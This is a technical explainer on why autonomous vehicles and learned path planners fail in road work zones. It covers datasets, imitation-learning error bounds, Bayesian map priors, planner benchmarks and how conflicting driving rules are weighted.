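For the collision estimate, cars that enter the same closure on the same night provide less information than cars at different closures. If the first car finds the lane empty, the next one probably will too. A cautious approach is to count all entries on one date as a single observation. The table shows how this changes the upper limit on the collision risk per entry. It includes the spring entries because Waymo's June report mentions no collision among them.

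| Incidents | Every entry counted separately | Entries on one date counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11 observations, limit 24% | 7 observations, limit 35% |
| Spring and autumn | 24 observations, limit 12% | 10 observations, limit 26% |

The right-hand column assumes that the three Burlingame cars were among the eight incidents through November 6, and that the other five happened on five different dates. If some of those five shared a date, there would be fewer observations and the limits would be higher.

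Correlation also makes it harder for Waymo to prove to California that a new repair works. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Sending 100 cars past each of 30 closures would also produce 3,000 passes, but would test the shared software on only 30 layouts.

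## Recognising a road that no longer matches the map or the training data

Distribution shift can take two forms. Let x be what the car observes and y the right action. The training data are samples from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

In covariate shift, the distribution of scenes, p(x), changes, so the car sees unfamiliar ones, but the right action for a given scene stays the same. A network trained on orange cones in daylight may encounter striped panels in the rain, which still mark an edge the car shouldn't cross.

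In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so a scene that looks familiar calls for a different action. A car can normally drive on in an empty painted lane, but in a work zone that lane may be closed.

A work zone may contain unfamiliar equipment, and its lane lines and permanent signs look the same as before but no longer show where to drive.

Whether a closed lane counts as concept shift depends on what the input x includes. If x includes every cone and sign, a closed lane looks different from an open one, and the problem is only an unfamiliar scene. But if the network has learned to use only the lane lines and the car ahead, it treats open and closed lanes alike. Sometimes the cones are also out of view, as they may be on the empty stretch past a taper.

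*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models (VLMs) struggle in work zones mainly because they detect cones and barriers but base their reasoning on things that were common in their training data, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. VLMs are trained on images and text and can describe a scene or, in some systems, propose a path. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers trained a model on explanations that tied each driving decision to the objects in the scene, and its predicted paths came 9% closer to those of human drivers. That fits their account, but most of the error remained.

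### Why the average hides work zones

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number for how wrong its outputs are, averaged over all the samples. Suppose work zones make up 0.5% of the samples and have 20 times the loss of ordinary driving. If the ordinary loss is 1, the average is

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 20 = 1.095

Halving the work-zone loss would be much better for road crews, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.050. Cutting the loss in ordinary driving by 5% would lower the average by about the same amount (0.995 × 0.05). An engineer who compared the two resulting networks by average loss would rate them as equal, although only one had improved around work zones.

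The 0.5% is invented but realistic for collections of driving images. Ghosh and colleagues, who built the ROADWork dataset, used a trained detector to search two large public collections. They found work zones in about 0.4% of the images in BDD100K, a US collection, and 2.3% of those in Mapillary, a global one. The detector probably missed some.

Engineers can give rare scenes more weight. If each work-zone sample counts ten times, work zones contribute 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the total, about as much as all ordinary driving. This corrects the objective but adds no new layouts. A network trained on the same few work zones ten times as often may memorise them. Someone must also find the work zones in the recordings first.

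### How one mistake leads to more

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. Human drivers rarely end up in a closed lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can matter. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation that a human driver would reach, and T the number of decisions on the drive. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, though, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unlike anything in its training data, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 wrong decisions. Adding this up over all the steps gives at most

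ε × T(T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned policy, π* is the human's policy, and J is the expected total cost of a drive, with a cost of at most 1 per decision. Some problems do produce this quadratic growth, so a tighter mathematical analysis alone can't remove it.

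A car that makes 10 decisions a second and spends 20 seconds in a work zone makes 200 decisions, so T is 200. If ε is 1 in 10,000, independent mistakes would average 0.02 per pass. In the worst case, the average would be about 2, a hundred times as high. Roughly 98% of passes would still have no mistakes, and the other 2% would contain a long run of wrong decisions.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

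1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain, and repeat.

DAgger teaches a driving policy what to do after its own mistakes. In tests, it beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game. To train a policy to drive near road crews, engineers would need a simulator, or a test driver ready to take over, because the method depends on letting the policy make mistakes.

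DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the situations DAgger has collected and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. When recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T², as before.

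A self-driving car can recover quickly from some mistakes in a work zone but not others. If it drifts between two cones, it can often steer back within seconds, but if it ends up on the wrong side of a concrete barrier, it has to stay there until the barrier ends. DAgger could make the second mistake rarer, but not easier to recover from.

Later theory confirmed that the benefit of querying an expert depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that querying gives no advantage over plain imitation in the worst case. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a later proof that DAgger keeps error growth linear when mistakes are recoverable.

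Engineers can also add noise while recording demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists this method, and cautions that experiments reporting large gains from DAgger-like methods typically didn't isolate the effect of the loss function. Some of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to compounding error.

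A system can also carry out several actions for each decision, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as a common way to limit compounding errors. If the car in the example committed to one second of driving at a time, T would fall from 200 to 20. But the car might take up to a second longer to respond when a flagger turned the paddle from SLOW to STOP.

### How an old map can outweigh fresh cones

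A map that still shows a closed lane as open gives the car a reason to doubt what its cameras show.

Suppose that a lane marked as open on the map turns out to be closed once in a thousand passes. The prior odds of a closure are then 1 to 999. The cameras now report cones across the lane, and such a report is 500 times likelier if the lane is closed than if it is open. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = (1 / 999) × 500 ≈ 0.50

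probability of closure = 500 / (500 + 999) ≈ 33%

If the software treats a lane as closed only when the probability of a closure exceeds 50%, the car will drive in, even though its cameras supplied strong evidence of one and the software calculated the probability correctly.

A prior of one in a thousand may be right across all lanes and hours, but it is too low for a freeway at 11 p.m. just after a ROAD WORK AHEAD sign. With a prior of one in ten, the same cones raise the probability to 98%. Data feeds on planned road work can supply this kind of prior.

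The 50% threshold is also a poor choice. Let C be how many times worse it is to enter a closed lane than to leave an open one unnecessarily. The car should leave whenever

p × C > 1 − p

At p = 33%, this holds if C is more than about 2. With workers in the lane, C is surely much higher, so the car should stay out even though it rates the lane as probably open.

More evidence helps only if it is independent. A closure sign that is ten times as likely to appear when the lane is closed as when it is open would raise the probability of a closure from 33% to 83%. But ten cones in a row aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because either one crew placed them all or one truck dropped them all. Software that multiplied the odds for each cone would soon calculate far too high a probability of a closure.

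A car may never calculate any of this explicitly. A network that receives the map as an input can learn to rely on it too much because the map was right in nearly every training example.

### When the route itself is void

A detour changes the car's route, while a lane closure usually doesn't. A route planner treats roads as a network of segments and searches for the best way through. When a crew closes a segment on the planned route, signs may show the new route only one turn at a time. The car has to read each sign, follow it instead of the planned route, and keep driving without data on where the detour leads.

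The car also has to record the closure. If it follows the first detour sign but leaves the closed segment in its road network, the planner may route it straight back at the next corner.

*Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial self-driving car missing a sign that read DETOUR with a left arrow. In a second case, a car missed an arrow board and didn't change its planned path. Both examples come from customers' social media posts, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The Waymos that missed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix are better documented.

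Temporary signs are hard to read because their wording varies so much. Ghosh and colleagues labelled 360 different texts and 62 kinds of graphics on them. Some signs, such as a notice that a Burger King is closed during construction, apply only to certain drivers.

A specialised text reader called Glass got 56% of the words right. Cropping each sign out of the picture and enlarging it threefold raised this to 60%. On small signs, the same method raised word accuracy from 13% to 32%. Signs that look small are often far away, so a car that can read them still has time to change lanes. At 65 mph, the car gets about 95 feet closer every second.

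### How the ROADWork researchers built their dataset

Ghosh and colleagues collected 9,650 labelled images in stages. They first took 2,338 pictures with a phone while driving around Pittsburgh. They then searched about 45 million video frames that a road-inspection project had recorded in US cities. Software for finding cones and other work-zone objects narrowed these to about 100,000 candidates, from which people chose 5,078.

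Next, the researchers trained detectors on these images and used the detectors to find 969 more in BDD100K and Mapillary. Another 1,265 images, some taken in rain, snow or darkness, came from further drives and from cameras on a Pittsburgh commuter bus. The researchers estimate that the first two stages cover about 5,000 work zones, counting images taken within 20 meters of each other as one site.

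The search method probably skewed the collection. The researchers set the software to accept even doubtful matches so that it would miss fewer work zones, but no human saw the ones it did miss. Unusual sites, such as a lone truck with flashing lights, may therefore be underrepresented.

Annotators outlined 15 kinds of objects, including cones, drums, barriers, workers, police officers and arrow boards. An existing model, Detic, drew some of the first outlines, but it mislabelled objects so often that the researchers discarded its labels and assigned the categories by hand. One person checked every annotation, and a single annotator wrote all the scene descriptions with a fixed vocabulary. This makes the annotations consistent, but a model can gain points by copying that annotator's style.

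### What pretrained models missed

The main score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A model earns a high score by finding most of the objects, naming them correctly, outlining them closely and producing few false alarms. An AP of 40 doesn't mean the model found 40% of the objects, because the score also penalises loose outlines.

Ghosh and colleagues first tested models that were trained on large general image collections and could search for any object by name. The best, Detic, scored 4.2. Some of this failure may be due to unfamiliar terms as much as poor vision, since few captions on the internet contain "temporary traffic control message board". The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and we can't judge how well a robotaxi company's own detectors work from their scores.

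Fine-tuning (further training on the new images) raised scores substantially, with a model called Mask DINO reaching 36.4. The researchers then used software to carry the hand-drawn outlines forward through the videos, which added nearly 12,000 labelled frames and raised the score to 39.0. On telling different sign graphics apart, Detic scored 1.1 and the best fine-tuned model scored 32.8.

They also tested Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects, on several collections. The table gives its AP before and after fine-tuning on ROADWork.

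| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROADWork | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Work zones found in BDD100K | 8.8 | 28.5 |
| Work zones found in Mapillary | 5.1 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary driving, Cityscapes | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| Ordinary driving, BDD100K | 23.6 | 23.7 |

After fine-tuning, the model did about as well on ROADWork as on ordinary street scenes. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but it suggests that cones and barriers aren't unusually hard to detect once a model has been trained on enough examples. The fine-tuning also didn't make the model worse at ordinary driving scenes.

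Descriptions of whole scenes were harder to fix. The researchers compared descriptions from LLaVA, a vision-language model, with human ones, using a score called SPICE that checks objects, their attributes and their relations. Fine-tuning raised the score from 9.9 to 42.7. The descriptions became more informative, but the model also began to mention work-zone objects that weren't there. Giving it a list of objects from a separate detector reduced these errors and raised the score to 46.6. With a perfect list the score reached only 49.9, so most of the remaining shortfall didn't come from missed objects.

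### Newer tests with lidar and simulation

ROADWork relies on single cameras, while many robotaxis also carry lidar. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 km of driving through and around a German highway work zone, by day and night, with six cameras and a lidar. They also built simulated work zones with signs and markings from six national or regional standards.

The researchers trained three detectors on different mixtures of data and tested each on the real work zone. The daytime scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how many objects a detector found with how accurately it estimated their position, size and direction.

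| Training data | Lidar only | Cameras only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 18.4 | 4.3 | 19.1 |
| Ordinary real driving | 55.8 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| Real work zone | 79.4 | 43.5 | 76.6 |
| Real work zone and ordinary driving | 79.7 | 47.4 | 81.3 |
| All three | 80.8 | 52.3 | 85.0 |

Detectors trained on ordinary driving did much worse, even though that data came from similar sensors. Adding cameras to lidar didn't prevent this, since the combined detector scored lowest of the three. Simulated data was nearly useless alone but improved every detector when added to real data.

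However, the measured advantage of work-zone training over ordinary training is probably too large. Xie and colleagues kept their training and test sequences separate, but both came from the same 6–7 km construction corridor. The detector trained there was tested on the same road and the same kinds of barriers, so part of its advantage wouldn't carry over to another site.

Their simulated images also raised Mask DINO's average score on ROADWork's American photographs from 38.0 to 43.2. But its score for objects that look large in the picture fell from 51.3 to 47.5. These are often the nearest objects, which give a car the least time to react.

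### Will more data solve it?

The case for more data is strong when the task is detecting work zones. Training on a few thousand labelled images turned a model that missed nearly everything into a useful one. Detectors trained only on American images also found work zones in Europe and Asia.

But the fine-tuned Grounding DINO model did worse on other datasets. Its score fell from 37.9 on ROADWork to 28.5 on BDD100K (a 25% drop) and 22.8 on Mapillary (a 40% drop). The true loss may be larger, because Ghosh and colleagues found these test images with a detector trained on ROADWork, which would have missed the work zones it couldn't recognise. Even between American cities, they measured a gap of 7.4 points, and a leading method for adapting a model to a new city didn't close it.

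New layouts can be a problem even when the objects stay the same. Sahu and colleagues trained a network on work zones in two simulated towns and tested it in four others. They counted a predicted boundary as correct if it was within half a metre of the true one on average, and scored the network with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false boundaries. F1 fell from 0.715 in the familiar towns to 0.174 in the new ones for the edges of work zones, and from 0.972 to 0.515 for lane lines. Adding lidar didn't help.

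This was one fairly small network in a simulator, and it learned from only two towns. A company with recordings from dozens of cities should do better, but how much better depends on whether work zones combine a few standard parts or keep appearing in new arrangements. Xie and colleagues build their simulation from six basic layouts, whereas Ghosh and colleagues write that no two work zones are truly alike. Both can be right, but a network benefits from the standard parts only if it learns to recombine them, and the results from the unseen towns suggest that this one didn't.

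Detection also depends on how the training images are labelled. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced their hand-drawn outlines with ones that a general model generated from boxes, the trained detector lost 5.2 points overall. This easier labelling method worked worst for arrow boards, which are rare but show drivers which way to go. The detector lost 26.9 points on them.

Waymo probably has plenty of raw recordings of work zones. Its cars drive two million miles a week, so if even 0.5% of those miles were in work zones, they would cover 10,000 miles of them. Its cars still entered closed freeway lanes in November, though nobody outside the company knows how many freeway closures were in its training data.

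More images mainly help with covariate shift, because they make unfamiliar objects familiar. For concept shift, the car also has to learn from the data what those objects mean for the lane ahead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained a vision-language model to identify which side of the road a work zone occupies. When its output specified a side, it was correct 92.7% of the time, but some of its proposed paths still ended on the side it should have avoided.

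## Tests of learned path planning in work zones

A car that has detected every cone still has to plan a path between them. Researchers usually test path planning on recorded drives. A model receives one or more camera images and outputs a short future path as a series of points, which the researchers compare with the path the human driver took.

### How to score a path

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points on the two paths. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the two last points. For a path of T points, where p̂ₜ is the predicted position and pₜ the human driver's,

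ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Suppose a model predicts that the car will go straight, but the human driver drifted left around some cones. Positions are measured in image pixels.

| Point | Predicted | Human | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (960, 900) | (957, 896) | 5 |
| 2 | (960, 800) | (954, 792) | 10 |
| 3 | (960, 700) | (936, 682) | 30 |

The ADE is (5 + 10 + 30) / 3, or 15 pixels, and the FDE is 30 pixels.

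Most of the error comes at the end of the path, which is typical of work zones. In the SAGE study, Liu and colleagues found that over 90% of recorded paths that turned away from the driver's earlier course did so in the last third. A model that always goes straight therefore places most of the path's points nearly correctly.

Neither measure accounts for direction, so an error of 30 pixels toward a trench counts the same as 30 pixels away from it. A pixel also covers more road far from the car than near it. Liu and colleagues estimated real distances by using traffic drums, which are at least 36 inches tall, for scale. On some predicted paths, the car would have overlapped a drum or marker by 0.36 to 0.48 meters. A path can therefore hit a drum while staying within half a lane (1.83 meters) of the human path.

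### Missing examples

Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested six vision-language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on drives from the ROADWork dataset. They counted a predicted path as a failure if it was off by more than 50 pixels on average (ADE) and by more than 100 pixels at its endpoint (FDE). Depending on the model, most predictions failed in 70% to 82% of the scenarios.

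The researchers then took the scenes that all six models got wrong. They described each scene as a graph of objects and their positions relative to the car, used software to group similar graphs, and merged the groups by hand into eight patterns. The table shows the six models' average results and those of REACT-Drive, the researchers' remedy.

| Pattern | FDE, six models | FDE, REACT-Drive | Collisions, six models | Collisions, REACT-Drive |
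|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense drums or cones on the sidewalk | 318 | 122 | 14% | 0% |
| Dead-end road | 550 | 110 | 8% | 2% |
| Interference from large work vehicles | 238 | 118 | 12% | 0% |
| Borrowing another lane | 326 | 38 | 12% | 17% |
| Lane shift across the work zone | 392 | 146 | 6% | 3% |
| Overreaction to signs | 308 | 83 | 6% | 0% |
| Accelerating through the exit | 329 | 69 | 7% | 0% |
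| Turning through the work zone | 514 | 127 | 8% | 12% |

Some of these labels describe an error and others name only a location, so the patterns show where the models fail more clearly than why they fail.

REACT-Drive builds a library of fixes. For each failure, a vision-language model receives the image, the wrong path and the correct one. The model fills in a short list of constraints, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane. It also writes code that blocks off part of the road and picks a destination. If the destination is off the drivable road or too far from the human driver's, the model tries again. When the car later meets a scene that closely resembles a stored failure, it runs the code saved for that failure. Otherwise it relies on the vision-language model alone.

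This reduced the average ADE across the patterns from 192 pixels to 55, and the FDE from 372 to 102. Both averages are still slightly above the researchers' thresholds for failure. It is unclear which model produced them, because one table lists the result under Qwen2.5-VL and another under GPT-4o.

When the car had to borrow another lane, the paths came much closer to the human ones but hit objects more often. Liao and colleagues explain that a path to the correct destination may have to pass close to work-zone objects. That is plausible, but the car still has to avoid hitting them.

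Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the recorded paths. Its ADE was 208 pixels, compared with an average of about 146 across the eight patterns without fine-tuning. Training on relevant examples shouldn't normally make a model worse, and in the WorkDrive study, Jiang and colleagues cut a newer Qwen model's error by a third with fine-tuning. The poor result may therefore come from how Liao and colleagues trained the model.

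Their evidence for more varied examples is better. On turns through work zones, the method's FDE was 703 pixels with only the first pattern in the library and 275 with the seven other patterns, although none of those seven covered such turns.

Sahu and colleagues created work-zone examples for WZPlanner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An operator placed cones and barriers and drove through each layout once. Software then replayed the scene in different light and rain and labelled the lane edges, work-zone edges and possible paths. This produced 149,478 synthetic images. The researchers also labelled 5,178 real images.

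WZPlanner's paths were on average 0.08 meters from the correct ones in the two towns used for training, but about 0.6 meters off in four new towns, which is a large error for a car driving beside a trench.

For a test on real roads, Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on three recorded drives and tested it on a fourth, recorded at night. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 for paths but only 0.51 to 0.55 for the edges of the work zone. The network could apparently predict the human's path on this drive without locating the work zone well. That could happen if the path was easy, so the 0.99 from this single drive is weak evidence of how the network would perform on harder layouts.

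### Missing reasoning or missing geometry

In WorkDrive, Jiang and colleagues tried to teach a model to reason about the cones it detects. They produced written explanations for the ROADWork drives in four steps:

1. Vision software lists the objects in each image, with their rough distance and whether they are near the driver's path.
2. A language model classifies what the driver did and picks the likely causes. When it picks the causes, it receives no later images.
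3. It combines the two into a sentence that gives the decision and the reason for it.
4. The language model GPT-5.2 scores the explanation, and the researchers keep those with at least 8 points out of 10. For the results below, GPT-5.2 also wrote the explanations, so it was grading its own work.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to output an explanation, then one of five steering directions, then the path. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward depended on whether the path's curve matched the stated steering direction.

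The researchers used 14,331 samples for training and 2,032 from other clips for testing. Every city appears in both sets, so the results don't cover new cities.

| Training | ADE | FDE | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05 | 49.83 | 19.0% |
| Recorded paths | 12.10 | 42.34 | 14.7% |
| Paths and explanations | 11.87 | 41.47 | 12.3% |
| The same, with steering directions | 11.01 | 38.35 | 11.5% |
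| The same, with reinforcement learning | 10.68 | 35.87 | 7.0% |

Recorded paths account for about four-fifths of the total reduction in ADE, although part of this may come from the model learning the output format. The explanations reduced ADE by only 2%, and adding the steering direction reduced it by a further 7%. With explanations written without the list of objects, the final ADE was 11.08 instead of 10.68. So these results are weak evidence that the models mainly lacked reasoning about cones.

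The last step is harder to interpret because its reward doesn't depend on whether the direction is correct. A model whose stated direction is left and which then steers left into a trench earns the full reward. Collisions still fell by 39%, perhaps because the training removed paths that wavered between two directions, but the study doesn't establish this.

SAGE first proposes paths, then chooses among them. Liu and colleagues trained it on 3,117 ROADWork drives and tested it on 2,306. One network proposes 60 paths from the visible road surface, and another proposes 60 that also account for cones, barriers and signs. A ranking program orders all 120 by shape and distance from objects. A vision-language model then outputs which side the work zone is on, a driving decision and its own path. SAGE uses that path only to rerank the 120 candidates, giving closeness to it a weight of 30%.

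A final check tests whether the chosen path enters the work area, crosses a line of cones, or ends on the side where the model has located the work zone. If the path does any of these, the check replaces it with a nearby candidate that does none of them, if there is one.

In 87% of the tests, at least one candidate was within 10 pixels of the human path. The best candidate had an average error of 6.0 pixels, but the one the ranking program chose averaged 12.9. More than half of the error therefore came from choosing the wrong candidate.

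With the model's output and the final check, the average displacement error (ADE) fell to 11.8 pixels and the final displacement error (FDE) fell from 34.6 to 30.5 pixels. The share of paths that hit an object, entered the work area or crossed the cones fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. On 137 difficult images, where continuing on the same course would have caused one of these failures, the share fell from 34% but was still 24%.

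The final check on its own raised the average displacement error very slightly, from 11.74 to 11.79, but reduced violations from 2.1% to 1.7%. A researcher who looked only at displacement error would have removed the check.

Liu and colleagues also tested a general-purpose vision-language model that had not been trained on work zones. Its ADE was 25.8 pixels, higher than the 21.5 pixels for a formula that continues the car's recent motion. OneVL, a driving model from Xiaomi that had been trained on ROADWork, had a slightly lower FDE than SAGE but more violations.

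REACT-Drive attributes the failures to too few worked fixes, WZPlanner to too few labelled layouts, WorkDrive to missing reasoning, and SAGE to poor selection among precise paths. We can't tell from their scores which explanation is right, because the tests differ. For example, REACT-Drive outputs 20 points per path, while WorkDrive outputs 15 and is given five points of the human's path to start from. REACT-Drive's ADE of 55 pixels and WorkDrive's of 11 therefore don't mean that WorkDrive is five times as accurate.

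The comparisons within each study are more useful, and several suggest that deciding which way to go is harder than drawing a smooth path. In WorkDrive, a direction such as "steer left" helped more than a written explanation. SAGE usually had a good path available but needed help choosing it. REACT-Drive's stored code also works largely by setting the destination and the side to pass on.

### Why a recorded drive can hide failures

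*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) defines open-loop evaluation as replaying recorded expert driving and measuring how closely a model imitates it. The REACT-Drive, WorkDrive and SAGE results are all open-loop. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its own actions determine what it observes next, as *DriveE2E* (2025) explains.

Suppose a model steers 20 centimeters too close to a row of cones. In an open-loop test, the model receives a small penalty, but the next image still comes from the human's drive, with the car in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the cones 20 centimeters closer. If the model has never learned to steer away from them, its errors can compound.

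The five starting points that WorkDrive and SAGE receive make the open-loop task easier still, because they come from a human who was driving correctly. In a closed-loop test, they would come from the model's own driving. SAGE's points lie on the stretch of road just past where the camera took the image, so a real car would have to drive that stretch before it could use them.

Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. If there are two safe ways around a hole, a model gets a large error for picking the one the human didn't take. And SAGE's paths contain no times or speeds, so the test can't distinguish a car that waits for a gap from one that drives straight into traffic.

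Test results also depend on how far ahead the planners plan. Xie and colleagues, who recorded the German highway work zone, compared two end-to-end planners on plans covering half a second to two seconds. One had a lower collision rate, and its advantage grew as the plans got longer.

Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. In DriveE2E, other traffic doesn't respond to the car, which makes interactions less realistic. *Comfortably Stuck* cites evidence that models given target points along the route learn to steer toward them as a shortcut. If such points led through a work zone's open lane, a model could pass the test without interpreting the cones.

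### Closed-loop results

Of the four systems, only WZPlanner has closed-loop results. Sahu and colleagues built 76 work-zone layouts in CARLA and ran each in clear weather, fog and a storm, for a total of 228 routes. They scored each route from 0 to 100 by multiplying the percentage completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other violations. A car that completes 80% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40.

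| Model | Driving score | Perfect routes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZPlanner, camera and lidar | 64.5 | 76 | 47 |
| WZPlanner, camera only | 62.8 | 69 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 87 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.0 | 3 | 261 |

SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, completed more routes perfectly than WZPlanner but did worse on the others. In an analysis of 64 layouts, the lidar version of WZPlanner led SimLingo by 5.0 points in driving score, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9 to 13.0, so the lead could be due to chance.

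The comparison also favors WZPlanner. The researchers trained it on work zones but didn't fine-tune the other models on them. Both versions of WZPlanner had a separate lidar and a hand-written rule that slowed or stopped the car for obstacles ahead. That rule may explain some of the difference in collisions, so the result doesn't prove that the trained network plans better.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo and another end-to-end model, LEAD, on 75 simulated work-zone routes. On Bench2Drive, a standard closed-loop benchmark, LEAD had scored 94.7 and SimLingo 85.1. On the work-zone routes, LEAD scored 39.1 and had a collision on 36% of them, while SimLingo scored 33.3 and had a collision on 45%. The routes were in towns from the models' training data, so unfamiliar streets can't explain the drop.

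SimLingo's score of 33.3 here and 60.5 in the WZPlanner tests shows how much a driving score depends on the choice of routes.

These simulated cars had to detect the cones as well as plan around them. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) removed the detection problem by giving each planner the positions of the surrounding objects. They built 3D scenes from ROADWork's dashcam videos. To check each scene, they replayed the human's drive in the simulator and kept the scene only if that drive scored above 90 out of 100. This left 2,201 scenes from 17 US cities.

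The researchers tested planners trained or designed for ordinary driving. In the main test, a planner lost points for leaving the lanes the human driver had used. They also ran one version that allowed any lane on the map and another without other traffic.

| Planner | Main test | Any mapped lane allowed | No other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
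| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Pluto with added safety rules | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

These tests are the most direct evidence that planning can fail even when detection doesn't. Removing the traffic helped most of the planners only a little, so the layout itself caused most of the difficulty. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. Pluto takes the center lines of the mapped lanes as input, which probably helps on ordinary roads but makes it more likely to stay in a lane that the crew has closed.

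The planners with hand-written rules did best, even though those rules were not written for work zones. One of them, PDM-Closed, drives cautiously and cannot change lanes well, so it avoided collisions but made little progress. Learned planners can improve with suitable data. As Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on work zones from more cities, its score rose until it matched that of the Diffusion Planner, which had learned only from ordinary driving.

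The planners' information was incomplete, however. The researchers converted every object into one of the simulator's standard categories, so a planner's input might include an object beside the road without identifying it as a sign closing the lane. The scenes also lack traffic lights, and the simulated drivers don't obey flaggers.

### How close these models are to deployed cars

REACT-Drive, WorkDrive and SAGE work from a forward-facing camera and output a path without a speed, while a robotaxi has lidar, maps and remote assistance. Their failures are therefore poor evidence of how often a robotaxi would fail. The closed-loop tests included speed and traffic, but they used public research models.

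This research is more closely connected to some carmakers. Liao and colleagues cite reports that Li Auto and Geely have begun using vision-language models in their driving systems. One of WorkDrive's researchers works in Xiaomi's car division, and Liu and colleagues built SAGE's vision-language model from Xiaomi's OneVL.

Speed is still a problem for the larger models. SAGE's vision-language model takes about 3 seconds to produce its full output, and a car at 65 mph travels nearly 300 feet in that time. SAGE can use its geometric ranking in the meantime, but the reported scores assume that the model's output for an image is ready in time to plan from that same image. WZPlanner's much smaller network takes about a hundredth of a second per image.

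None of the four teams let its system drive a real car through a work zone. The "physical" experiment by Liao and colleagues used 100 images from 15 real sites, on which two of the researchers had drawn the correct paths. The team considered a test with an automated car too dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether a planner's score in their simulated work zones predicts how it would do on the road.

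## When one driving rule must override another

A planner with the position of every cone can still steer a car into a closed lane, because driving rules sometimes conflict. A car shouldn't cross a line of cones or hit a truck stopped ahead. When it can't obey both rules, its software has to prioritize one. Waymo blamed its spring 2026 freeway entries partly on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

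### Adding up the costs

One method gives each rule a cost and adds the costs up:

total cost = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v measures how badly a path breaks a rule, and w is the weight of that rule. The car takes the path with the lowest total.

Suppose the penalty for crossing a cone line is 40, and the penalty for a predicted hazard in the car's lane is 100 times the hazard's probability. For simplicity, assume that entering the closed lane avoids the hazard completely.

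| Probability of the hazard | Cost of staying in lane | Cost of entering the closure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 40 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Enter |

The choice changes at 0.4. In both rows the software has detected and counted the cones. A prediction error can also change the choice. If the true probability is 0.3 but the software estimates 0.5, the car enters the closure, even though nobody has changed the weights.

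The penalty of 40 for entering is hard to set because it has to cover dangers that the car can't detect. Suppose hitting a worker has a penalty of 10,000, and entering carries a 1% chance of hitting one hidden behind a parked truck. That adds 100 to the penalty for entering, for a total of 140, so the car should stay in its lane even if the hazard ahead is certain. Software that detects only empty pavement may put the chance of hitting anyone at zero, and would then enter when the probability of the hazard is 0.5.

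Small penalties can also add up. If each minute in a queue adds a penalty of 10, a five-minute queue adds 50, and the car would enter the closed lane if the penalty for crossing cones were lower than that. An engineer can raise the penalty for crossing cones, but then has to check the new number against everything it might be weighed against.

Researchers often combine driving goals, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and keeping passengers comfortable, into a weighted sum. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) list three widely used benchmarks that do this, CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM, and object that weights don't specify which goal should take priority when goals conflict.

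### Putting the rules in order

A strict ranking compares paths on the most important rule first, and on the next rule only if they tie. It is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way.

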